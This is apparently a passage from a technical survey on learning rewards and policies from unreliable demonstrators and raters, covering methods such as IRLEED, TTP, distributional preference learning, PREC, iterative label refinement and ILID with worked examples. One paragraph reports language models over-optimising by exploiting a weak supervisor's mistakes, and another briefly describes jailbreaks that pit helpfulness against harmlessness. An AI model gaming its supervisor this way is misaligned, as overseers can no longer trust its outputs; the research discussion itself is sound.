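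Because IRLEED lets each demonstrator's reward deviate from a shared one, it could set the shared reward to zero and attribute everything each demonstrator wants to their deviation. Beliaev and Pedarsani penalise large deviations to prevent this, but many combinations of shared reward and deviations still fit the data equally well. They give no guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward function than a method that ignores differences between demonstrators.

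### How a consistent group comes to look expert

Now suppose that Ben and Carl are driving to the airport while Anna drives to the harbour. All three take the correct exit for their own destination 95% of the time, and the two destinations call for the same exit at 60% of junctions. Ben and Carl agree at 90.5% of junctions, and Anna agrees with each of them at 58.1%. The formula now gives Ben and Carl a reliability of 95% and Anna 59%, because it measures how often each driver takes the correct exit for the airport. The model fits these recordings perfectly, so checking its fit would not reveal the mistake.

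ILEED would make the same mistake. Suppose that at one junction Anna always turns left and Ben and Carl always turn right, on 100 trips each. If left is the best policy, ILEED must treat the 200 right turns as coin flips, which have a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. If right is the best policy, it must treat only Anna's 100 left turns as coin flips, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. It therefore rates Ben and Carl as experts and Anna as random. This result depends on the number of recordings rather than the number of people, so if Anna had contributed 300 trips, ILEED would have rated her as the expert.

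IRLEED can represent Anna as a precise driver with a different goal, but it must still estimate the shared goal. The penalty on deviations pulls that estimate towards the drivers' average. If eight of ten drivers overrate the drawbacks of motorways by 2 units and the other two judge them correctly, the sum of squared deviations is smallest when the shared reward overstates them by 1.6 units.

The experiments with these three methods largely did not test this case. Most of the simulated demonstrators erred at random. IRLEED's demonstrators had biased rewards, but in the grid world Beliaev and Pedarsani drew each demonstrator's reward independently from a distribution centred on the true reward, so the biases tended to cancel out.

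### Declaring a limit for each demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do without a model of how people err. Engineers instead declare a bound εₖ for each demonstrator, a limit on how far that person's return falls short of the best possible one. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the bounds hold:

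R = {r : best possible return under r − demonstrator k's return under r ≤ εₖ, for every k}.

The *feasible reward set* is the intersection of one set for each demonstrator. It is unrelated to the feasibility score, which concerns what a body can do. To make the bounds comparable, Kim and colleagues require the rewards for all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to 1. Returns are then averages between 0 and 1.

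In an invented example with a single choice, the coast road is better than the motorway. Let g be the reward for the coast minus the reward for the motorway, so that g lies between −1 and 1. Dana takes the coast on 90% of her trips, so her average loss per trip is 0.1 × g if the coast is better and 0.9 × |g| if the motorway is better. With a bound of 0.1 on that loss, her set contains the values of g from −0.11 to 1. Eli takes the coast on only 20% of his trips and loses up to 0.8 per trip on average, so his correct bound is 0.8. That bound allows every value of g, so the intersection of the two sets is Dana's set.

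Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the intersection. Kim and colleagues prove that the intersection shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's bound is lower than the greatest loss that any surviving reward function implies for them. For Eli, both numbers are 0.8, so adding him doesn't shrink it. Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check but much stricter. For example, the existing demonstrators might have visited 1,000 state-action pairs, while a new one spends 30% of their time on pairs nobody else has visited. A bound below 0.3/1,000, or 0.0003, then guarantees that the intersection shrinks. The threshold is so low partly because rewards that add up to 1 are tiny when spread over many pairs.

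### What the sets can recover

Two theorems limit how wrong a surviving reward function can be, measured by how much the truly best policy would lose under it. The first applies when some demonstrator, or a weighted mixture of demonstrators, behaves almost like the best policy. The loss is then at most the distance between the two behaviours plus the average of the demonstrators' declared bounds, using the same weights. Dana's distance from always taking the coast is 0.2, because she takes the coast 10 percentage points less often than that and the motorway 10 points more often. Adding her declared bound of 0.1 limits the loss to 0.3, though the actual worst case is 0.11.

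The second theorem relies on coverage, meaning that each seriously wrong reward function would push at least one demonstrator over their declared limit. If this holds, every demonstrator can be poor. Suppose three junctions matter equally, each has a left and a right exit, and left is always correct. Three drivers each take the wrong exit at a different junction, and engineers correctly declare at most one mistake for each driver. There are eight possible lists of correct exits. The first driver's record leaves four of them possible, because it could be entirely correct or wrong at any one of the three junctions. The second driver's record reduces the four to two, and the third driver's leaves only the true list.

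In the full method, however, the learner does not know how much each junction matters. This leaves a gap that no number of imperfect demonstrators can close, which Kim and colleagues do not discuss. Blending a wrong reward function with a constant one leaves the best policy unchanged but shrinks every loss in proportion to the wrong function's share. When the lowest declared bound is 0.1, a blend of 10% wrong reward and 90% constant reward satisfies all the bounds. The loss can reach zero only if engineers declare at least one demonstrator perfect.

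The loss also predicts behaviour poorly. A reward function that puts the motorway ahead by 0.01 counts as nearly right, but a car that maximises it takes the motorway every time.

Kim and colleagues recognise that weak and constant reward functions survive, so they add a rule for choosing among the survivors. The rule selects the reward function under which the average demonstrator outperforms a baseline policy by the most. Engineers must know or assume that this baseline is much worse than the demonstrators. Dana and Eli take the coast on 55% of trips on average. With a baseline that chooses at random, the rule correctly selects g = 1. If we add a second driver like Eli, the average falls to 43% and the rule selects g = −0.11, so the car takes the motorway even though every bound is correct. The demonstrators as a group are now worse than the baseline, which violates the rule's assumption.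 With a baseline that always takes the motorway, the rule would again select g = 1.

### Comparison with likelihood and rankings

Kim and colleagues prove that two common alternatives can leave a large error where their theorem guarantees a small one. Suppose one driver takes the coast on 99% of trips, with a bound of 0.01, and many others always take the motorway, with a bound of 1. The first theorem limits the loss to 0.03 however many motorway drivers there are. A method that picks the most likely reward function under the Boltzmann formula must fit all the recordings, so with enough motorway drivers it rates the motorway above the coast by any margin below 1.

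In the proof, each demonstrator's β depends only on the declared bound and stays fixed while the learner fits the reward. The proof therefore does not cover methods that estimate β, though the calculation with Anna, Ben and Carl suggests that these methods can also favor the majority.

The proof for rankings uses three routes and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best route, two mostly take the second-best, and one always takes the worst. The learner receives correct rankings that place each of the first three above the last but don't compare the first three with one another. Since two of the three comparisons involve the second-best route, the most likely reward function assigns all the reward to that route and none to the best one. Intersecting the sets avoids this error because the first demonstrator has a declared bound of zero, which the rankings don't reveal.

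In the main experiment, an agent crosses a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that move it elsewhere. Each demonstrator knows some portals and acts as if the rest did not exist. The table shows the average loss of the truly best policy under the learned reward function, over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Intersected sets | Likelihood method |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.428 | 0.594 |
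| Twenty, who know from 1 to all 20 portals | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One, who knows one portal (second series) | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The last row is the most striking because none of those demonstrators was close to optimal. However, Kim and colleagues used the same bound, 0.1, for every demonstrator and fixed β at 1 for all of them in the likelihood method. The comparison therefore does not show how the sets would perform against VILD or IRLEED. All the demonstrators also wanted to reach the same square.

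The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls in place of the others. Kim and colleagues tested how often the learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one mistake. Their method did so in 64% of cases with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The likelihood method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% expected if every answer got the same score. They did not train a model with the learned scores, so the experiment measures only how well the method ranks answers.

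### One bound set too low

Both theorems assume that no declared bound excludes the true reward function. Suppose the true value of g is 1 and engineers overrate Eli, whose real loss is 0.8. His bound requires 0.8 × g to be at most the declared figure, so it also limits how large g can be. Dana's bound of 0.1 is still correct.

| Bound declared for Eli | Surviving values of g | Value selected against a random baseline |
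|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | −0.11 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | −0.11 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 only | 0 |

A bound of 0.4 or 0.08 removes correct reward functions and keeps the wrong ones. At 0.08, the car still takes the coast, though the preference is weak. At zero, only g = 0 remains, because Eli uses both roads and can lose nothing only if they are equally good. The car then has no reason to choose the coast. Adding demonstrators cannot fix this, because intersecting more sets never restores a reward function that has been removed.

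The learner also gets no warning that a bound is wrong. Even contradictory bounds never leave the set of possible reward functions empty, because a constant reward function satisfies any bounds. The version for language models penalises violations instead of forbidding them, which can reduce the effect of a wrong bound but does not identify it.

Setting every bound high is safe but uninformative, as Eli's correct bound shows. Kim and colleagues suggest that engineers who don't know the right values start with loose bounds and tighten them while checking how well the result performs on validation data. This requires a measure of success from outside the demonstrations, which engineers could also use to check the demonstrators directly.

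## What happens when the people who rate AI outputs are unreliable or disagree?

If raters err at random, a reward model trained on their comparisons still tends to rank outputs correctly, given enough comparisons. If some raters consistently prefer the worse output, the learner can detect them and reverse their answers, but only by assuming that they are the minority. If raters disagree because they want different things, a single reward model has to compromise between them without accounting for how much each of them cares.

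### Fitting one reward model to many raters

A *reward model* is usually a neural network that gives each output a score. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two outputs into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other, and engineers adjust the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 73% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, the best fit puts A's score 1 above B's. The network normally gets no information about who made each choice.

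In an invented example, four raters compare two replies. Reply A is 2 points better than reply B, so a reliable rater chooses A 88% of the time. Some of the four raters choose at random, and others are *inverted*, meaning they choose the worse reply 88% of the time.

| Raters | Choices for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 reliable | 88% | 2.0 |
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 79% | 1.3 |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 69% | 0.8 |
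| 2 reliable, 2 inverted | 50% | 0 |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 31% | −0.8 |

Raters who choose at random shrink the gap between the reward model's scores for the better and worse replies, but they don't reverse it. With one reliable rater and three random ones, the better reply still scores 0.4 higher. Inverted raters, who favor the worse reply, cancel out reliable ones, and once they are in the majority, the reward model scores the worse reply higher.

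Random errors can still do a lot of harm when the number of comparisons is limited. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) measured this in *B-Pref* with simulated raters, because nobody knows a real person's reward function. One rater follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A short-sighted rater gives less weight to the earlier parts of a clip, so the step 22 places before the last counts about a tenth as much as the last one. Two others never give a wrong answer, but one calls similar clips a tie and the other skips pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour.

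Two standard methods learned fairly well from the raters who made no mistakes, but often badly from those who did. On the hard task of teaching a four-legged robot to walk, letting raters declare ties or skip questions led to better results than having them answer every question perfectly. Forcing raters to choose between near-equal outputs may therefore do more harm than good.

How often real raters err is harder to establish. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) cites earlier work in which raters disagreed about 25% of the time, and estimates of the error rate that range from 5% to 38%. The disagreement rate alone doesn't determine the error rate. If every question has a right answer and each rater errs independently with probability e, two raters disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 25% when e is about 15%. But two randomly chosen raters would also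 disagree about 25% of the time if nobody erred and 15% of raters wanted the opposite of what the others wanted.

Engineers can distinguish random error from different goals by asking the same rater the same question again, provided the rater has forgotten the first answer. Raters will contradict themselves 25% of the time if random error explains all the disagreement, and never if different goals explain all of it. This test doesn't detect systematic bias, because a biased rater gives the same wrong answer twice.

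Rajaram and colleagues also propose a method, SARA, that relies less on individual comparisons. It sorts the clips into a preferred set and a rejected set, learns what the clips in each set have in common, and rewards a new clip for resembling the preferred set. A wrong answer puts two clips in the wrong sets, but it doesn't force the model to rank that pair wrongly. SARA's results stayed stable with up to 20% of the answers flipped, while competing methods lost up to 73% of their return on individual datasets. Every method got worse when 40% of the answers were flipped.

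Rajaram and colleagues describe proving convergence with noisy preferences as an open challenge. The guarantee by Bukharin and colleagues, described earlier, applies only when the share of wrong answers shrinks as the dataset grows.

### A trust parameter for each rater

If the data record who made each comparison, the learner can estimate a trust parameter t for each rater:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t(R(A) − R(B)))).

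At t = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. At t = 0, the rater chooses at random, however large the gap. At t = −1, the rater chooses the better reply only 12% of the time when the gap is 2. Such a rater is as informative as a reliable one, because once the rater is known to be inverted, the learner can reverse every answer.

The learner has to estimate the rewards and the trust parameters together, and this creates an ambiguity. The probability depends only on t multiplied by the gap in reward. Changing the sign of both leaves the product unchanged, since (−t) × (−gap) = t × gap. Suppose three raters choose A 88% of the time and a fourth chooses it 12% of the time. Two explanations fit equally well:

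| Explanation | R(A) − R(B) | t of the three | t of the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| B is better | −2 | −1 | 1 |

Both explanations give every recorded choice the same probability, so collecting more comparisons can't show which is right. Yet a chatbot trained on the wrong explanation would learn to give the worst replies it can. The same ambiguity arose with the drivers Anna, Ben and Carl, whose rates of agreement are also consistent with Anna nearly always taking the wrong exit.

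As with the Boltzmann formula, the learner also can't determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, but neither affects which output ranks higher. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that no other ambiguity remains if two conditions hold. The comparisons must link all the outputs, directly or through other outputs. The raters must also be linked, directly or through other raters, where a direct link means that two raters have judged the same pair. Without shared pairs, the learner could reverse one rater's answers without reversing anyone else's.

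### Letting the larger camp decide

Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by how they start training. Their algorithm, TTP, initially gives every rater the same positive trust and every clip of behaviour a reward of zero. While the clips' rewards are all equal, a rater's answers give no evidence about whether the rater is reliable, so the trust values barely change. The first update to the reward therefore counts every rater equally, and the larger camp determines its direction.

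As gaps appear, TTP adjusts each rater's trust. On average, the change is proportional to

(how often the rater chooses A − how often the formula predicts A) × (R(A) − R(B)).

When the gap is 1 and the rater's trust t is 1, the formula predicts that the rater will choose A 73% of the time. A reliable rater does, so their trust stays at 1. A random rater chooses A 50% of the time, which pushes t by −0.23, and the push disappears only when t reaches 0. An inverted rater chooses A 27% of the time, which pushes t by −0.46, and the push disappears only at t = −1.

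TTP also rescales the trust values so that the largest has size 1. When it updates the reward, it gives extra weight to raters whose trust is far from zero in either direction. Random raters therefore lose influence early, while raters who give inverted preferences keep theirs.

Hosseini and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with four raters who each judged different pairs. They counted a run as a success if the learned reward's correlation with the true reward was above 0.5. For comparison, they also started training from large random rewards.

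| Raters | Success from zero rewards | Success from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 inverted | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 inverted | 0% | 62.5% |

If the rewards start at large random values, the first trust updates favour whichever raters happen to agree with an arbitrary ranking, and later updates reinforce that choice. Starting the rewards at zero makes the outcome predictable, but it will be wrong when most raters give inverted labels.

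The team then tested TTP on all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and inverted raters in a group of ten. TTP found the right direction in about 99% of runs when reliable raters outnumbered inverted ones, did about as well as chance when the two were equal, and learned the reversed reward when inverted raters outnumbered reliable ones. Random raters made little difference, except near a tie. Reliable raters can outnumber inverted ones even when they make up only 30% of the group, as with three reliable, two inverted and five random raters. This matches the earlier finding that scattered irrelevant demonstrations did much less harm than irrelevant demonstrations that were consistent with each other.

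The robot experiments used four simulated raters, one of them inverted or random. In one task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a goal. With one inverted rater, TTP succeeded in about 85% of trials, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters out individual comparisons that look wrong, succeeded about half as often as TTP, and a method that weights all raters equally almost never succeeded. RIME was not designed for inverted raters, so this comparison favours TTP. With a random rater instead, every method learned something and TTP's lead shrank. The raters again judged separate pairs, so the proof does not cover these experiments, and TTP relied on the shared neural network to connect the raters' answers.

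In a walking task with five raters (two reliable, two random and one inverted), TTP reached a return of 533 after 500 comparisons. It reached only 263 when a third random rater replaced the inverted one. The inverted rater's answers were useful once TTP had learned to reverse them, but this advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. When inverted raters dominated the group, more comparisons did not help as they did elsewhere.

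Hosseini and colleagues suggest that future work could determine the direction using information from outside the ratings, such as verified examples, instead of counting raters.

### When an inverted rater wants something else

Suppose three raters prefer short replies and a fourth prefers detailed ones. TTP would give the fourth rater a trust of −1 and count each of their votes for detail as a vote for brevity. With an ordinary reward model, the fourth rater's choices would narrow the reward gap between short and detailed replies from 2 to 0.8. TTP would restore the gap to 2, as if all four raters wanted brevity. This correction is right if the fourth rater is a saboteur but wrong if they have a different, legitimate preference, and both kinds of rater can produce identical comparisons.

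*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both unreliability and disagreement as cases of *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity, passing errors, and circumstances that only the rater can see. The instruction the rater received is also hidden context, as when developers combine ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness.

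In one example, a company trains a chatbot to advise school students on applying to college and asks its customers which advice they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and no use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to provide less of this information, which helps the majority slightly and harms low-income students a great deal.

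With invented numbers for how much each piece of advice is worth to a student, the example looks like this:

| Advice | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay tips | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Grant information | 1 | 12 | 3.2 |

Grant information is worth more on average, but if every student chooses the advice that is worth more to them, 80% choose essay tips, and the reward model scores essay tips higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If grant information were worth 1,000 to low-income students instead of 12, the comparisons would not change. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical scores by least squares would recover the averages, but this requires every student to report values on the same scale.

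With more than two options, the reward model provably ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs and a model flexible enough to give any option any score. Intuitively, the best fit matches each option's predicted average win rate to its observed one, and an option with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate.

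This gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose there are six topics: essay tips, grant information and four others that matter little to anyone. High-income students rank essay tips first and grant information second. Low-income students truly prefer grant information first and essay tips second, but they could claim to rank essay tips last.

| Answers from low-income students | Average win rate of essay tips | Average win rate of grant information |
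|---|---|---|
| Honest | 96% | 84% |
| Strategic | 80% | 84% |

With strategic answers, the reward model ranks the grant first, even though 80% of students still prefer essay tips to the grant. The outcome also depends on the four unimportant topics, because without them low-income students would have no way to lower the essay tips' win rate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. A wide distribution is a sign that the ratings depend on information the model doesn't have. They tested this on combined ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness. Many *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, work by setting those two aims against each other. Penalising replies with widely spread scores made the reward model much less likely to score the harmful answers higher. But a wide distribution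 shows only that ratings conflict, so engineers must still find out why and decide what to do.

### Keeping several reward models

Another way to handle disagreement is to stop fitting one reward function to all raters. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a method that infers a hidden description of each user and makes the reward depend on it. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) proposes treating each group's preferences as a separate objective and searching for policies that cannot be improved for one group without making another worse off.

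*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the reward model into four sub-networks called experts. Each expert scores a clip of behaviour in its own way, and another network weights the scores according to what happens in the clip. For a hopping robot, one expert seemed to specialise in stability and another in forward progress. The weights depend on the clip and not on the rater, so each clip gets one final score, which has to be a compromise if two raters want opposite things from it.

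Robots trained with PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on six simulated movement tasks with ratings from 100 people, compared with 77.4 for the same network with a single expert and 67.3 for a version of RIME. On five manipulation tasks, PrefMoE led the single-expert network by only about one point, and the single-expert network did better on two of them, opening a door and closing a window. Yuan and colleagues suggest that raters largely agree about what counts as success in those tasks.

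A further test supports this explanation. Four experts did about as well as one with ratings from 10 people, but clearly better with the same total number of comparisons from 100 people. If the gain came only from the larger network, it should have appeared with 10 raters too. PrefMoE was also less affected by errors. After Yuan and colleagues flipped a further 30% of the answers at random, PrefMoE kept 88% of its original score, while the single expert kept 74%.

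Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, go further and give different users different robot policies. Their method, PREC, sorts users into a small number of groups chosen in advance rather than giving each user a separate policy, partly because a few dozen ratings are too few to learn from and partly because manufacturers may have to validate each policy. In the United States, for example, the requirements for medical exoskeletons include software validation and clinical evaluation.

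PREC first trains a network, without using any ratings, to predict how the robot's state will change, which teaches it to describe movements. It then alternates between assigning each user to the reward model that best explains their ratings and retraining each reward model mainly on its own users' ratings. Ratings from other users keep a small weight so that a reward model with few users doesn't overfit.

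The tests used 30 simulated users who gave different weights to three features of movement, such as stability and energy efficiency. In the main comparison, each user rated 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. The researchers added the kinds of error that Lee and colleagues defined, changing 16% of the ratings in one set of tests and 28% in another. They measured the average satisfaction of all users, the average among the least satisfied 30%, and the geometric mean, which falls when satisfaction is unequal.

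PREC with three or five groups did best on all three measures and all four robot bodies when there were no added errors, and this pattern largely held with errors. It outperformed both a single policy for everyone and a separate policy for each user. On a two-legged walker, the average score among the least satisfied users was 0.48 with PREC and 0.19 with a version that lacked both the pretrained network and the small weights for outsiders.

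Grouping avoids reversing a minority's answers because PREC accepts each user's ratings as given, but this means it accepts mistakes too. If a user consistently rated unsafe movements as good, PREC would treat the ratings as unusual tastes and put the user in the group that matched them best. The experiments did not include such users, and none of the preferences came from real people.

### When raters cannot tell which answer is right

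People are usually good judges of what they like, but when they rate a mathematical solution or code, they often can't identify the right answer. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, studied how this affects the two usual stages of training a language model after it has learned from large amounts of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate written answers, much as in behavioural cloning. In *preference optimisation*, it learns to favour the answers that raters choose. Ye and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model without fitting a separate reward model.

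The experiments required tasks with known answers, so they used school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely. Small language models acted as the unreliable supervisors. One version of the small model wrote flawed demonstrations, and another chose between pairs of answers. The larger models that learned from them had 3.5 to 35 times as many parameters.

In all four combinations of task and model, the larger model outperformed the supervisor whose answers it had imitated in supervised fine-tuning, but it fell well short of the same model trained on correct answers. DPO then added little or nothing, and sometimes made the model worse. DPO did improve the model when a perfect judge chose between answers to the mathematics problems, even after training on flawed demonstrations.

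The researchers attribute the failure to over-optimisation, in which the model learns to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. DPO has an adjustable penalty for moving the model away from its starting point. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty led to over-optimisation, while a strong one prevented the large changes needed to correct errors the model had learned from the demonstrations.

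An alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then answers the questions in the other half, whose existing answers it has not memorised. The supervisor compares each new answer with the old one, and preferred new answers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round. A fresh model then trains on the corrected data, so it doesn't directly inherit the previous model's errors.

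The supervisor only has to be right more often than wrong. Suppose 100 proposed replacements would change whether an answer is correct, with 50 fixing a wrong answer and 50 replacing a correct one with a wrong one. A supervisor who is right 60% of the time accepts 30 of the improvements and 20 of the mistakes, a net gain of ten correct answers. When Ye and colleagues replaced answers without asking the supervisor, performance fell.

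Label refinement beat DPO in all four settings, but the gains were modest. Over six rounds, the plotted results for both methods fall within about 4 percentage points of each other in the smallest setting and about 8 in the largest.

The team repeated the test with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain random forests, a machine-learning method, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced that answer with a model's correct explanation. Label refinement improved the model in both rounds, while DPO either improved it slowly or levelled off, depending on the penalty. The results most resembled the earlier tests with flawed demonstrations and reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers could judge answers fairly well even though they had little time to write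 them.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that time pressure may be a poor substitute for lack of knowledge. A hurried worker can often still recognise a good answer, but someone who doesn't understand the subject may consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a correct one. If that happens in more than half of the comparisons that matter, label refinement will make the demonstrations worse with every round.

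## How much does a small set of trusted examples help?

A small set of trusted examples can help a lot, even when nearly all the other data is poor. In published tests, scoring a fifth of the data, adding a single expert recording, and using 25 test runs each brought large improvements on some tasks. But trusted examples show what is relevant only in situations like the ones they came from. Providing them also requires someone who can recognise good behaviour, which is easier for a simple task such as travelling to a harbour than for human values.

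### Scoring a fraction of the data

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, have people give some recorded actions a *confidence score*, the probability that the action came from an optimal demonstrator. They argue that scoring is easier than demonstrating, because a basketball fan can judge a play they couldn't make themselves.

Their simpler method, 2IWIL, first trains a classifier on both scored and unscored actions to predict the missing scores. It then trains GAIL on all the data, weighting each action by its score divided by the average score. In the steering example, where 10 relevant cars turn left and 90 irrelevant ones turn right, a rater who scores 20 cars would typically give about two left turns a 1 and 18 right turns a 0. If the classifier extends this correctly to the other 80 cars, the right turns get zero weight and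 the imitator turns left.

The other method, IC-GAIL, avoids passing the classifier's mistakes on to the imitator. It blends the imitator's behaviour with the non-optimal data, estimated from the low-scoring examples, and trains the imitator until the blend looks like the whole dataset. Because the non-optimal part is the same in both, the imitator has to match the optimal part. When α is small, the imitator makes up too little of the blend to affect the comparison much, so Wu and colleagues set its share to at least 70%, although this no longer matches their theory.

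The experiments used equal amounts of data from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones, so α was about a third, and a random 20% of the data was scored. The simulated ant, for example, had 120 scored actions and 480 unscored ones. On a scale from 0 for random behaviour to 1 for the optimal policy, GAIL reached about 0.2 for the walker and at least 0.4 for the other four bodies when it was trained on only the scored data, weighted by the scores. With the unscored data added, IC-GAIL came close to optimal on four of the five bodies. 2IWIL learned faster than IC-GAIL but performed slightly worse.

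The scores came from a program that had already learned from the demonstrations, so the experiments don't show how well people would do. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm, but a cautious rater makes a systematic error. If every left turn gets 0.9 and every right turn 0.1, the 90 right turns have the same total weight as the 10 left turns, and the imitator wrongly turns right half the time.

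People may also find it hard to score a single moment of a robot's movement. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no confidence scores for its comparison with 2IWIL and IC-GAIL, so it used each demonstrator's normalised reward instead.

*SPRINQL*, by Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, uses a coarser judgement. Engineers sort the demonstrations into levels of expertise, and the learner fits a reward that is higher for the better levels. This works for reliability but not for relevance, because a skilled driver going somewhere else, such as the airport, has no natural place on a scale from novice to expert.

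### Weighting by resemblance to trusted demonstrations

Engineers can also collect a few trusted demonstrations separately and look for similar behaviour in the rest of the data. Xu and colleagues did this in 2022 with discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC). A discriminator learns to distinguish trusted from untrusted actions, and the policy clones untrusted actions more strongly when they look more like trusted ones.

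The difficulty is that some untrusted actions are good, and an ordinary discriminator would learn to reject them. The training loss, as *Offline Imitation Learning with Variational Counterfactual Reasoning* (2023) sets it out, corrects for this:

loss = η × (penalty for rejecting trusted data) + (penalty for accepting untrusted data) − η × (penalty for accepting trusted data).

Suppose a tenth of the untrusted data is relevant and looks just like the trusted data. If η is 0.1, the last term cancels the penalty for accepting that tenth, so only the penalty for accepting irrelevant data remains.

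*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) weights each untrusted action by 1/(1 − d), where d is the discriminator's output. If d is 0.9 for the left turns and 0.1 for the right turns, their weights are 10 and 1.1, so the two groups again have the same total weight, before counting the trusted recordings. The weight is never below 1, so the discriminator can't exclude the right turns even if its output for them is 0. To cut the right turns' share of that weight to 10%, d would have to be about 0.99 for the left turns.

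*Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset* (2023) proposes weighting each action by how common it is in the trusted data divided by how common it is in all the data, so the weight can fall to zero. In its experiments, this worked whether the extra data came from a noisy expert or from a policy's whole training history, while DWBC did well in only one of the two cases.

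Both weights favour actions that resemble the few trusted ones. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) points out that they therefore waste good demonstrations from situations the expert never visited.

### Judging an action by where it leads

Yue and colleagues address this with the ILID method, which checks whether an action leads to a state that a trusted demonstrator visited. Suppose the slow car is in a side street that no trusted driver used, but a driver in one of the untrusted recordings turns left there and comes out on the coast road. That left turn is useful to the slow car, even if the driver then went on to the airport.

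ILID trains a discriminator on states alone, uses it to find states in the untrusted data that resemble trusted ones, and selects the K actions that came before each of them. It then trains a policy to imitate the trusted data and the selected actions. It leaves out selected actions from states that the trusted data already covers, because they might contradict the trusted demonstrators. On a half-cheetah controlled from images, the score rose from 25 with K = 1 to 42 with K = 20 and stayed there for larger values.

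Yue and colleagues tested the method on 21 tasks, each with 1,000 untrusted trajectories. In the tasks where a simulated body learned to run or hop, the trajectories came from random behaviour, so almost none showed the task. In the table, a score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert.

| Task | Trusted trajectories | Cloning trusted data only | Cloning all data | DWBC | ILID |
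|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1 | −16 | 31 | 23 | 63 |
| Hopper | 1 | 17 | 8 | 78 | 69 |
| Ant in a medium-sized maze | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| Handling a pen | 10 | 40 | 3 | 36 | 75 |
| Kitchen task | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Lifting, from images | 25 | 49 | 29 | 47 | 90 |

ILID scored highest on every task except the hopper. DWBC did better than training on the trusted data alone for the ant and the hopper, but not for the other four tasks in the table. Yue and colleagues explain that mazes and manipulation require long, precise sequences of actions. A policy that has learned only actions resembling the expert's cannot recover from a mistake. The DWBC results come from a rival team, but tuning is unlikely to explain such a wide gap on the mazes.

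They also prove that if the environment is deterministic and enough recordings lead back to trusted states, the policy's expected loss need not grow in proportion to the length of the task, as it can with ordinary cloning.

The method fails if the untrusted demonstrators never reach a state that resembles a trusted one, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. It also relies on the demonstrators and the imitator having the same dynamics.

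### Trusted recordings made only in daylight

In an invented example, engineers have ten trusted trips to the harbour, all recorded in daylight. They also have 100 untrusted trips, half of them by day and half at night. Twenty of these are relevant, ten by day and ten at night. Three discriminators would each accept all ten trusted trips:

| What the discriminator uses | Untrusted trips accepted | Relevant share of these | Relevant night trips accepted |
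|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight only | 50 | 20% | 0 |
| Route only | 20 | 100% | 10 |
| Route and daylight | 10 | 100% | 0 |

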